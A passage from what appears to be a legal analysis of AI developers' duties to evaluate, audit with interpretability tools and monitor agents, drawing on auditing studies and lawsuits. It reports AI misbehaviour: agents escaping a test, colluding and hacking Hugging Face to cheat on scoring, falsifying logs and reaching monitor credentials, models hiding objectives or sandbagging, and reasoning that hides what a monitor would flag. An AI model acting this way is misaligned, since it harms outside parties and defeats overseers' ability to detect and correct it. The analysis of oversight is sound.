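This may help explain why OpenAI's results differed from AISI's. OpenAI reported from its own evaluations that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In AISI's scenarios, however, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be accurate, since the scenarios differed. But a developer with only its own tests would have seen only the more favourable result and had no reason to doubt it, which is a fairly good argument for using an outside evaluator as well.

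A model can also get a low score because practical obstacles stopped it from completing an attack. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles, including a puzzle that stopped it from opening an account, whereas Claude Opus 5's reasoning mostly cited the attack being out of scope or harmful. A model stopped only by practical obstacles may attack more often once it becomes more capable.

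Testing can itself hurt people, as the July incident showed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests built by one of its evaluation partners. In four cases, Claude models entered real companies' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases but missed the fourth. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

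AISI discovered its own incident because security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A careful evaluator now has to isolate and monitor tests, and someone harmed by a badly isolated test could argue that the evaluator was negligent.

### Must developers run evaluations?

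Suppose a developer releases a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without testing whether it can hack, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyer could answer the five questions about a new device fairly confidently. Hacking tests work well enough for two independent testers to find the same trend. The developer could have hired a firm such as Irregular. The tests cost little to run compared with the damage, and good isolation controls most of the risk they add. As for existing measures, the developer couldn't sensibly decide how strong its safeguards should be without knowing what the model could do.

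The hospital would also have some academic support. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that ordinary people can't predict harmful AI behaviour, so whether anyone can foresee it depends largely on how carefully the developer investigates. It proposes that courts ask whether the developer ran state-of-the-art evaluations or was "willfully blind". On this view, a developer can't call a danger unforeseeable if it avoided the test that would have revealed it. This is a proposal for how courts should adapt the law, but it fits the reasoning about the tugboats without radios, since several leading developers already use such tests.

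The developer's lawyer would have two good replies, the first about causation. If the developer had already installed its strongest available filters, a test result might have changed nothing, so the hospital would have to show that a careful developer would have delayed the release, restricted access or found a better safeguard.

The other reply is that nobody agrees on which test to run. Zero Energy belongs to a government institute, and a developer can't simply buy it. A behavioural test might carry even less weight in court, because the model might have passed only because it recognised the test. If five experts recommend five different tests, it's hard to call a developer careless for leaving out any one of them.

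These replies limit the duty without removing it. The lack of an agreed test is a reason not to require any particular one, but it doesn't justify running none. Failing to run any serious test for a major danger in a leading model that can act by itself would very probably be a breach. Omitting one particular test usually wouldn't be, unless it covered a danger the developer already knew about. Whatever a negligence court decides, the largest developers must already evaluate their models under the European Union's AI Act.

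The danger of agents attacking outsiders is now known. AISI published its incident report in August 2026, and within three months its researchers had written a test with 100 scenarios. Petri, the simulation tool behind the test, has an open-source version. A developer selling a hacking agent in December 2026 could build a similar test, and would find it hard to explain why it hadn't. This work falls between acquiring a test and developing one, because the tool exists but the scenarios have to fit the product.

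Less capable models need less testing. A small firm whose model only corrects spelling doesn't need to test it on a cyber range, because the model has no way to attack anyone and the test would prevent no harm.

### How researchers read a model's internal activity

Behavioural tests are weakest when a model recognises them or conceals something. Interpretability might help, because it doesn't depend only on what the model writes. As a model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations. The simplest way to read them is a linear probe, a formula that turns one list into a single score. To build a probe for deception, researchers:

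1. collect examples in which the model is honest and others in which it deceives
2. run the model on them and record the activations at one layer
3. find weights that produce high scores for the deceptive examples and low scores for the honest ones
4. choose a threshold, then check the probe on examples it hasn't seen.

Suppose there were only three activations, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, with weights 0, 2 and 1. The score would be 0 + 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7, so a probe with a threshold of 1 would flag the example. This takes almost no computing, so a developer with a working probe could apply it to every answer. But the probe has learned only what separated the examples it was trained on. If most of the deceptive ones happened to be long, it might be measuring length rather than deception.

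To use a probe, researchers must already know what they are looking for, but feature-finding methods don't require this. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large stock of patterns while using only a few at a time. That restriction tends to produce patterns, called features, that each match something recognisable, such as French text or criticism of government. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They can then run new prompts and see which labelled features activate.

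Another method uses an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in ordinary words. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern, such as one associated with honesty, to a model's activations as it runs and see how its answers change.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal. The researchers trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters, and not to reveal that it was doing so. If a reward model wrongly favoured answers containing a joke, for example, the language model might learn to put jokes in medical advice.

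Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, as Anthropic later described. Between them, the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability and training-data analysis. Three found the hidden objective. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

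This is encouraging for audits in general, but it is less informative about interpretability, since a team that can search the training data may not need to examine the model's internals. It also suggests that a developer is much better placed than an outsider to find a hidden objective, because the developer has the data.

Anthropic has since used audits of this kind on models it planned to release. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4 that looked for hidden goals and excessive agreement with users, among other things. The company's alignment and interpretability researchers then worked together on AI agents that could help with later audits. Anthropic also says methods from the hidden-objective experiment informed its audits of production models.

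A lawyer could use Anthropic's audits of its own models to show that such audits are practical for a large developer. They are weaker evidence of an industry custom, because they concern one company, and Anthropic has continued to question how reliable they are. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, to test whether an audit would expose them.

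### When simpler methods worked better

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of these tools. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

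With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best additions were tools that used another AI model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the model under investigation. They raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Sparse autoencoders added little, and steering the model towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which gave the agent false leads.

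An example can make a tool look more impressive than it is if it leaves out how other tools performed. In one case, some models were sceptical of AI regulation but revealed it only when discussing particular laws. On one version, the agent found this scepticism in one of 16 investigations using chat and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation helped it decide where to look. Two of the prompting tools did better than the sparse autoencoder, succeeding in 15 of 16.

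The results also depended on how the researchers trained the models. For models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Nobody knows which of these models a real model with a hidden flaw would resemble.

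AuditBench has limits as evidence against interpretability. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often failed to use the information its tools provided. A more capable agent, or a human expert, might do better with the same information. Sheshadri and colleagues also implanted each behaviour by narrow training, and behaviours implanted this way may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually.

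Probes did better in a second experiment, though the auditors did not. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests, which would make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. It also gave the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

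The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged all three that didn't. The probes gave better evidence than the transcripts and correctly identified one of the models hiding its abilities. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust them.

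In a second round of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. They got two out of five right, which is still worse than guessing. The more useful finding was that training a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full ability. This sometimes improved harmless models too, so it couldn't reliably show which models had been hiding ability. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's full ability doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding it.

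The models were built to deceive, and only one team audited them, so the scores shouldn't be read as predictions for real audits. They do suggest that a developer worried about hidden abilities should try training the model briefly before relying on a probe.

### Must developers use interpretability?

The best argument that interpretability is already required starts from the weakness of the other tools. Mythos 5 gave the right answer when questioned and then attacked anyway, and newer models often recognise tests. A developer who knows this and still relies on tests and interviews is using evidence it has reason to doubt. Probes take little compute to run once built, and Taylor and colleagues found them considerably better than reading transcripts at detecting hidden abilities. Anthropic has shown that a developer can fit a deeper audit into a release schedule.

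Suppose a developer releases a shopping assistant that secretly steers customers towards the developer's own products, and the customers sue, arguing that a sparse autoencoder would have revealed the bias. The developer's expert could reply that AuditBench found that such tools added little on average, and that plain chat reliably exposed self-promotion. This evidence would weaken the claim about interpretability, but it would also give the customers a better argument that the developer should have spent longer testing the assistant through ordinary conversation.

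The same difficulty would arise in most cases today. Anyone trying to prove that interpretability was obligatory has to show that it would have found the flaw when cheaper methods would not have, and the published comparisons rarely show that. False alarms add to the cost, as they did with the eye test in Helling. Much of interpretability is also still the kind of cutting-edge research that Choi would not expect a reasonable developer to use.

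As of December 2026, a general duty to use interpretability seems unlikely, but a narrower one is more plausible. Suppose a developer has already built a deception probe for its own model, has checked it on realistic examples, and knows that the model usually recognises behavioural tests. Running the probe before release would take an afternoon. If the developer didn't run it, and the model deceived customers in the way the probe would have flagged, the omission would look careless even though no other company had such a probe.

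A duty to acquire interpretability tools is harder to establish, because a probe or autoencoder built for one model generally has to be rebuilt for another. A duty to develop new methods is harder still to establish because, as Rane writes, even an AI system's creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong after a crash.

This could change fairly quickly. Sheshadri and colleagues mention work by Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than prompting did. A developer has both versions of its own model, so if this method also worked on the large, mixed training that companies use, it would be easy to adopt and would start to resemble the tug radios in The T.J. Hooper.

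### Running a test without relying on it too much

A developer that meets a duty to run a test can still be careless in how it treats the result. Suppose a developer runs an agent through 300 realistic scenarios and it never attacks anyone. If the agent's true rate of attack were 1%, the chance of seeing no attacks would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the test makes a rate much above 1% unlikely, but can't rule out lower ones. At a rate of 0.5%, the agent would attack about 5,000 times in a million similar tasks.

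That calculation assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that the agent behaves the same way in both. If the agent recognised the test, a clean result would be much weaker evidence, and running another 3,000 scenarios wouldn't help.

Bad results are more informative than good ones, though they aren't conclusive either. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. This seems sensible, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. An alarm from a probe deserves less weight, since a double negative may have caused it. A careful developer would investigate the alarm before retraining the model.

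OpenAI's approach to GPT-6 Astra is a reasonable way to act on an uncertain result. Before the release, OpenAI's preliminary tests didn't prove that the model had reached the Critical level, and it said only that it could not rule this out. A developer that can wait for proof of a danger before preparing for it has a reason to prefer weak tests, but if it has to prepare until it can rule the danger out, weak tests lead to more safeguards. The same approach would lead a developer to limit which systems a new agent can reach, even after 300 clean runs.

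## Whether monitoring of running systems has become obligatory

An agent that passes 300 test runs may still misbehave once in a thousand real tasks, so developers also monitor systems while they are running. Failing to do so has become harder to justify for two reasons. The extra computing that Anthropic's classifiers need fell from 23% to about 1% between 2025 and 2026, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test that some of OpenAI's best monitors didn't cover.

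### From a request to an alert

Suppose a software company asks an agent to repair a login page. The agent reads some files, runs some commands and reports back. A monitoring system typically handles this in four steps:

1. It logs the request, the commands, their results and the final answer. It may also log the reasoning that the agent writes out as it works.
2. A classifier, which is a model trained to tell harmful text from harmless text, gives this record a score. A general-purpose language model can do the same job, usually at greater cost.
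3. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the action or sends an alert.
4. A person reads the alert and decides whether to stop the agent, suspend the user or do nothing.

Published accuracy figures mostly measure how well monitors score actions, but the other steps matter just as much. If a monitor flags nine in ten dangerous acts but staff stop the agent after only half of those alerts, monitoring prevents 45% of the dangerous acts.

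Public products often have several layers of safeguards. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and trust-based access among the safeguards against hacking.

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. In *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post, an OpenAI staff member wrote that the monitor was then GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read everything each agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. According to IT Brief Australia, most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups.

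### What monitors catch and what they cost

Anthropic has published the most useful figures for a public product. Its classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. An updated version did better, and in a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% against the unprotected model to 4.4%.

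According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that version still added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which made it hard to use in practice. The paper's newer system refuses 0.05%. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the share of traffic wrongly refused is slightly lower.

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%. The figure is low because a probe that needs little computing screens the model's activations in every exchange and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. If the stronger classifier added 20% to the computing for each exchange it read, for example, using it on 5.5% of exchanges would add only 1.1% overall.

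The stronger classifier also reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some attacks got past the old version with answers that looked harmless in isolation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system is 40 times cheaper than a classifier that reads every exchange in full. United Nations University mistakenly gives this figure as a comparison with the previous version, from 2025. The fall from 23% to about 1% is a better guide to the saving over that version.

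There is less evidence on how well monitors catch an agent that misbehaves of its own accord. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitor read tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the monitor, and no real session reached the highest severity level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately.

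A reader of OpenAI's post objected that this last comparison is a low bar. That seems right, because employees report only what they happen to notice, and an agent that hid its actions well might escape both them and the monitor. A better test is to plant misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitor finds. The OpenAI staff member replied that such testing had become a high priority. Until someone publishes the results, nobody outside the company can know what share of misbehaviour the monitor misses.

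### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This helps a monitor because the same command can have an innocent or a worrying purpose. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be repairing the login page or looking for a way around its restrictions, and its reasoning often shows which.

Monitoring can also show developers what to fix. IT Brief Australia describes a case in which an agent tried to disguise a forbidden action before switching to a permitted one. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became less frequent but didn't disappear.

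Monitoring a model's written reasoning may not keep working. If developers reward reasoning that looks good as well as good results, a model may learn to leave out whatever a monitor would object to and still do it. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to score written reasoning during training. It has accidentally scored the reasoning of several models and found no clear harm, but it expects that enough of this pressure would make the reasoning less informative. Future models might also do more of their thinking in internal activations and write less of it down.

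A model may also not report a copy of itself. OpenAI's staff member accepted this concern and said the company checks each session with several monitors, including older models. Including older models helps if they make different mistakes.

A developer that relies on a model's written reasoning therefore has to keep checking that the reasoning is informative. If it tested its monitor in 2026 and never again, it would have little idea by 2028 whether a lack of alerts meant that nothing was wrong.

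### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

About 1,200 AI agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

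OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had several warnings:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July.
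- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in.
- **19 and 20 July.** A further alert led OpenAI to investigate, and by the second day it had connected the activity to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face therefore detected the intrusion first, and OpenAI found out several days later that its own agents were responsible. The California Attorney General states in the complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report instead describes its own alert on 19 July, after which the two companies talked and matched their evidence.

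A lack of alerts was only part of the problem. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the break-in, but the people who read it let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the July alert didn't understand why the message board mattered. This fits Grady's observation that a new safety device gives people new chances to be careless.

The monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they already covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding. The company believes the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

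That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. The estimate is fairly good evidence that such a monitor could have prevented the harm, but weaker evidence that the version available in July would have done so. And since staff had dismissed the June alert, another alert might not have been enough. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

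METR's investigation can't establish whether the monitoring was adequate, because it didn't cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR noted no removal that was important to its conclusions. So METR provides independent evidence of what the agents in the incident did, but most of what the public knows about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

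A log is much less useful to a monitor or a court if the agent can edit it. METR found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their own records because they wrongly believed that someone would check how they had reached their answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were misleading in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that its monitors see.

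### The attorneys general's letter

On 3 August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing the company of testing a model "without reasonable controls or oversight" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve its records, including any recommendations for more human monitoring of its tests.

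They based these accusations on press reports and Hugging Face's account, because OpenAI didn't publish its technical report until 26 August. Some of the press reports would be important if true. According to one, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and according to another, the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The letter doesn't prove either claim, but it put OpenAI on notice that the states regarded oversight of tests as a legal matter.

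The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way. This request is hard to reconcile with the case for evaluations, since stopping such tests might itself be careless. Requiring OpenAI to monitor the tests would address the danger more directly than stopping them, unless no monitor could make them safe enough.

### California's lawsuit

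California sued on 16 November 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with up to 100 others whom the state has not yet named. The state makes two legal claims:

- Under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, it argues among other things that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.
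- Under the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares, it argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

California's main allegation is that OpenAI developed advanced models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". The state calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable and accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state told the court agents had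 in some cases reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

No court has found any of this to be true, but OpenAI has admitted some of the underlying facts, including the earlier warnings and the lack of reasoning monitors on these tests. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", a difference a lawyer would notice. Both statements include the words "with the benefit of hindsight", which matter because a court must disregard hindsight when judging whether someone was careful.

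Neither claim is for negligence, so California can win without proving that OpenAI fell below the standard of care. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise could be misleading even though no other laboratory provided it. The nuisance claim is closer to the question of care, because a judge deciding whether the tests interfered unreasonably with the public would probably consider which precautions were available. But a ruling for the state might not establish that developers in general have to monitor their tests. A negligence claim by Hugging Face would raise that issue more directly.

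The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom the company had misled. The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices. An order to monitor every test of a powerful agent would affect the company more than a $400,000 fine, and other developers might adopt the same monitoring to avoid being sued.

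No ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. The latest public development was a 22 November newsletter in which Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

California had to use these older laws partly because SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own safeguards.

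### OpenAI's argument from custom

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). His claim has some support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

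However, the statement is incomplete as a defence based on custom, because Pusateri referred only to a problem that the laboratories share, not to the precautions they usually take. If every laboratory knows that agents can escape from tests, an escape is easier to foresee, which helps California. The other companies' announcements came too late to show what OpenAI should have foreseen in early July, but OpenAI had seen its own agents reach the internet in May.

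OpenAI would have a better argument if it could show that its competitors monitored their tests no more closely than it did. The staff member who described its internal monitor in March wrote that, as far as they knew, other laboratories were doing worse on monitoring. But the T. J. Hooper decision allows a court to find that a whole industry has lagged, so a court could hold OpenAI liable even if it had done more than its competitors, though that may seem unfair. AISI discovered its own July incident through security monitoring, so it was evidently possible to monitor a test well enough to notice an escape.

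OpenAI's lead in monitoring can also count against it, because it already had a reasoning monitor and knew it was useful. A competitor without one could dispute whether it had a duty to acquire one. OpenAI would have to explain why it used its monitor on employees' coding agents but not on agents it had told to hack. Westpac similarly ran automated checks on customers' payments but left out the pattern it had been warned about.

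Pusateri may also have meant that California should have sued the other companies too. Even if that complaint about the state's choice of targets is justified, it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful. Bonta's office had in any case announced that it was watching the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

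### Internal tests and public products

The five questions about a new device give different answers for a test inside a laboratory and for a product that anyone can use.

Monitors work in both public products and internal tests, but the main threat differs. Users of a public product can try thousands of jailbreaks until one succeeds, and Anthropic has measured how well its classifiers resist this. In an internal test, the main danger is the agent itself, and the best evidence is OpenAI's retrospective check of its own monitor. Hacking tests are harder to monitor because almost everything the agent does looks like an attack. OpenAI notes that its usual classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but they would presumably have flagged the assigned task too, so the alerts would have given staff very little information. A useful monitor has to distinguish the systems the agent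 is allowed to attack from those it isn't, and reading the agent's reasoning helps with that.

Leading developers can get the tools for either setting, since they have models that can read logs and Anthropic has published how its two-stage system works. Adapting an existing monitor to a new kind of test takes some engineering, but much less than inventing one.

A monitor probably prevents more additional harm per task in an internal test than in a public product, because the product has other protections. OpenAI found that its usual instructions and software setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 1% of tasks without these protections and in 0.01% with them. A monitor that stops nine in ten attacks would prevent 90 in every 10,000 test runs but fewer than one in every 10,000 uses of the product.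 If customers used the product ten million times, though, the monitor would prevent 900 attacks, so the number of uses can make up for the lower danger of each one.

Cost used to be a good argument against monitoring public products. Suppose a chatbot costs $100 million a year to run, and a classifier would prevent $5 million of expected harm. If the classifier needed 23% extra computing, it would cost $23 million, and leaving it out would not be negligent under the Hand formula. If it needed only 1%, it would cost $1 million, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. The lower refusal rate also strengthens the case for monitoring, because each wrongful refusal wastes a customer's time.

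The burden of monitoring an internal test is mostly computing, staff time and interrupted experiments, since there are no customers to refuse. OpenAI reported 1,000 alerts in five months for its coding agents, or about seven a day. If each took half an hour to review, the work would fill less than one full-time job. Hacking tests would surely produce more alerts per run, but there are far fewer hacking tests than coding sessions.

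OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the classifiers, since a classifier that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability. That reason doesn't justify running the test unwatched, because a monitor that only reads the record and alerts staff would leave the score unchanged unless staff had to step in. The missing oversight is therefore much harder to excuse than the missing guardrails, though the attorneys general complained about both together.

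The added risks also differ. To monitor a public product, a company has to process private conversations, and an alert about a particular user may oblige it to act. In a test that involves only machines, privacy matters much less, and the greater risk is that the agents attack the monitor. In July, according to Axios, they reached credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor therefore has to run somewhere the agents can't reach, and staff shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing has happened.

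These answers make a fairly strong case that a developer who already has a reasoning monitor must use it when testing highly capable agents with access to tools. OpenAI can still dispute that this duty applied in July 2026, since it describes the attack as the first known case of agents acting together offensively without permission. By December, no one can make that argument. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a close competitor would find it hard to claim that the precaution is impractical.

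The duty to monitor a public product depends on what the product can do. A company that sells a model capable of serious hacking would probably be in breach if an attack happened because it left out a filter that would have added 1% to its computing costs. A company whose chatbot suggests recipes has much less harm to prevent, and might reasonably rely on user complaints and occasional checks.

A duty to develop better monitors than these would be harder to argue for. OpenAI is still working towards systems that automatically shut down a dangerous test, and a court is unlikely to require other firms to invent them first. In June, however, the staff on call already had an alert and could have advised stopping the test without any new technology.

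## How knowledge gained from oversight tools changes liability

A firm that had no obligation to run a monitor still has to respond to what the monitor finds. Oversight tools make harm foreseeable, so they raise the standard of care even where the law doesn't require firms to use them. The staff who advised in June 2026 that OpenAI's hacking test could continue are harder to defend because they had seen an alert.

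### From an alert to a breach

Negligence law holds people responsible only for harm that a careful person in their position would have foreseen. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its monitor in log-only mode and believes its agent wrongly overrides an interaction warning about once in a million orders. In March the log records 40 such mistakes in 100,000 orders, or one in 2,500, and a manager reads it on 1 April. The agent is no more dangerous than before, but the chain now knows that these mistakes are 400 times as common as it thought. Under the Hand formula, a precaution that previously looked wasteful may now be well worth its cost. If the chain changes nothing and a patient falls ill on 10 April, that patient has a much better case than one who fell ill in February.

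The patient could still lose. The log might have been so full of false alarms that no careful manager would have trusted it. The chain might also have responded well enough, for example by having pharmacists check every flagged order by hand. And if nobody had opened the log, the chain could say it didn't actually know. The law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn at work, but it's less settled whether a company knows something that only its software has recorded.

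The patient could then rely on constructive knowledge, which is what a firm would have known if it had looked as carefully as it should. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a shopper slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody could say how long it had been there. The Supreme Court of California held that a jury could infer from the lack of a recent inspection that the milk had been there long enough for a careful shop to find it, so not having looked did not protect Kmart.

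An AI company's constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known, depends on which evaluations and monitors a careful firm would have run. That is harder to specify than how a shop should inspect its floor, and it raises the five questions about new devices again. Most of that argument is unnecessary if the company had actual knowledge of the risk.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home and then five pupils and an educational assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for what the victims' families allege was "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). The company banned the account, but she opened another. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the police but didn't,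 and came forward after the shooting.

Victims and families began suing in March. British Columbia filed its own case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. It argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). It wants damages to help pay for the recovery and, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

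OpenAI mainly argues that it had no duty to tell anyone. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes its argument that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, and says ChatGPT refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. In September it had asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

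OpenAI's full argument about the duty to warn became public only on 7 December 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it yet. Four days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chats quoted in the case, except for narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

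OpenAI can hardly deny that it knew something was wrong, since it banned the account. Whether it owed a duty is harder to settle, because American law doesn't usually require anyone to warn strangers about a dangerous person, even when warning them would be easy, unless they have a special relationship with that person or the victim. But a company whose own activity adds to the danger owes ordinary care. Reporting by the magazine Mother Jones, as summarised by the Canadian Press, suggests that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device. If that is right, the plaintiffs may not need to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar like a therapist's with a patient.

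The 1,800 refusals could help either side. They suggest that the safeguards often worked, but also that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected signs of trouble, and a lawyer could ask why nobody was counting the refusals at the time.

Causation is uncertain too. A call in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months to act, but it's hard to know what they would have done with a report of alarming conversations. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, but his apology doesn't show that a call would have changed the outcome or that the law required one.

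### Doe v. OpenAI

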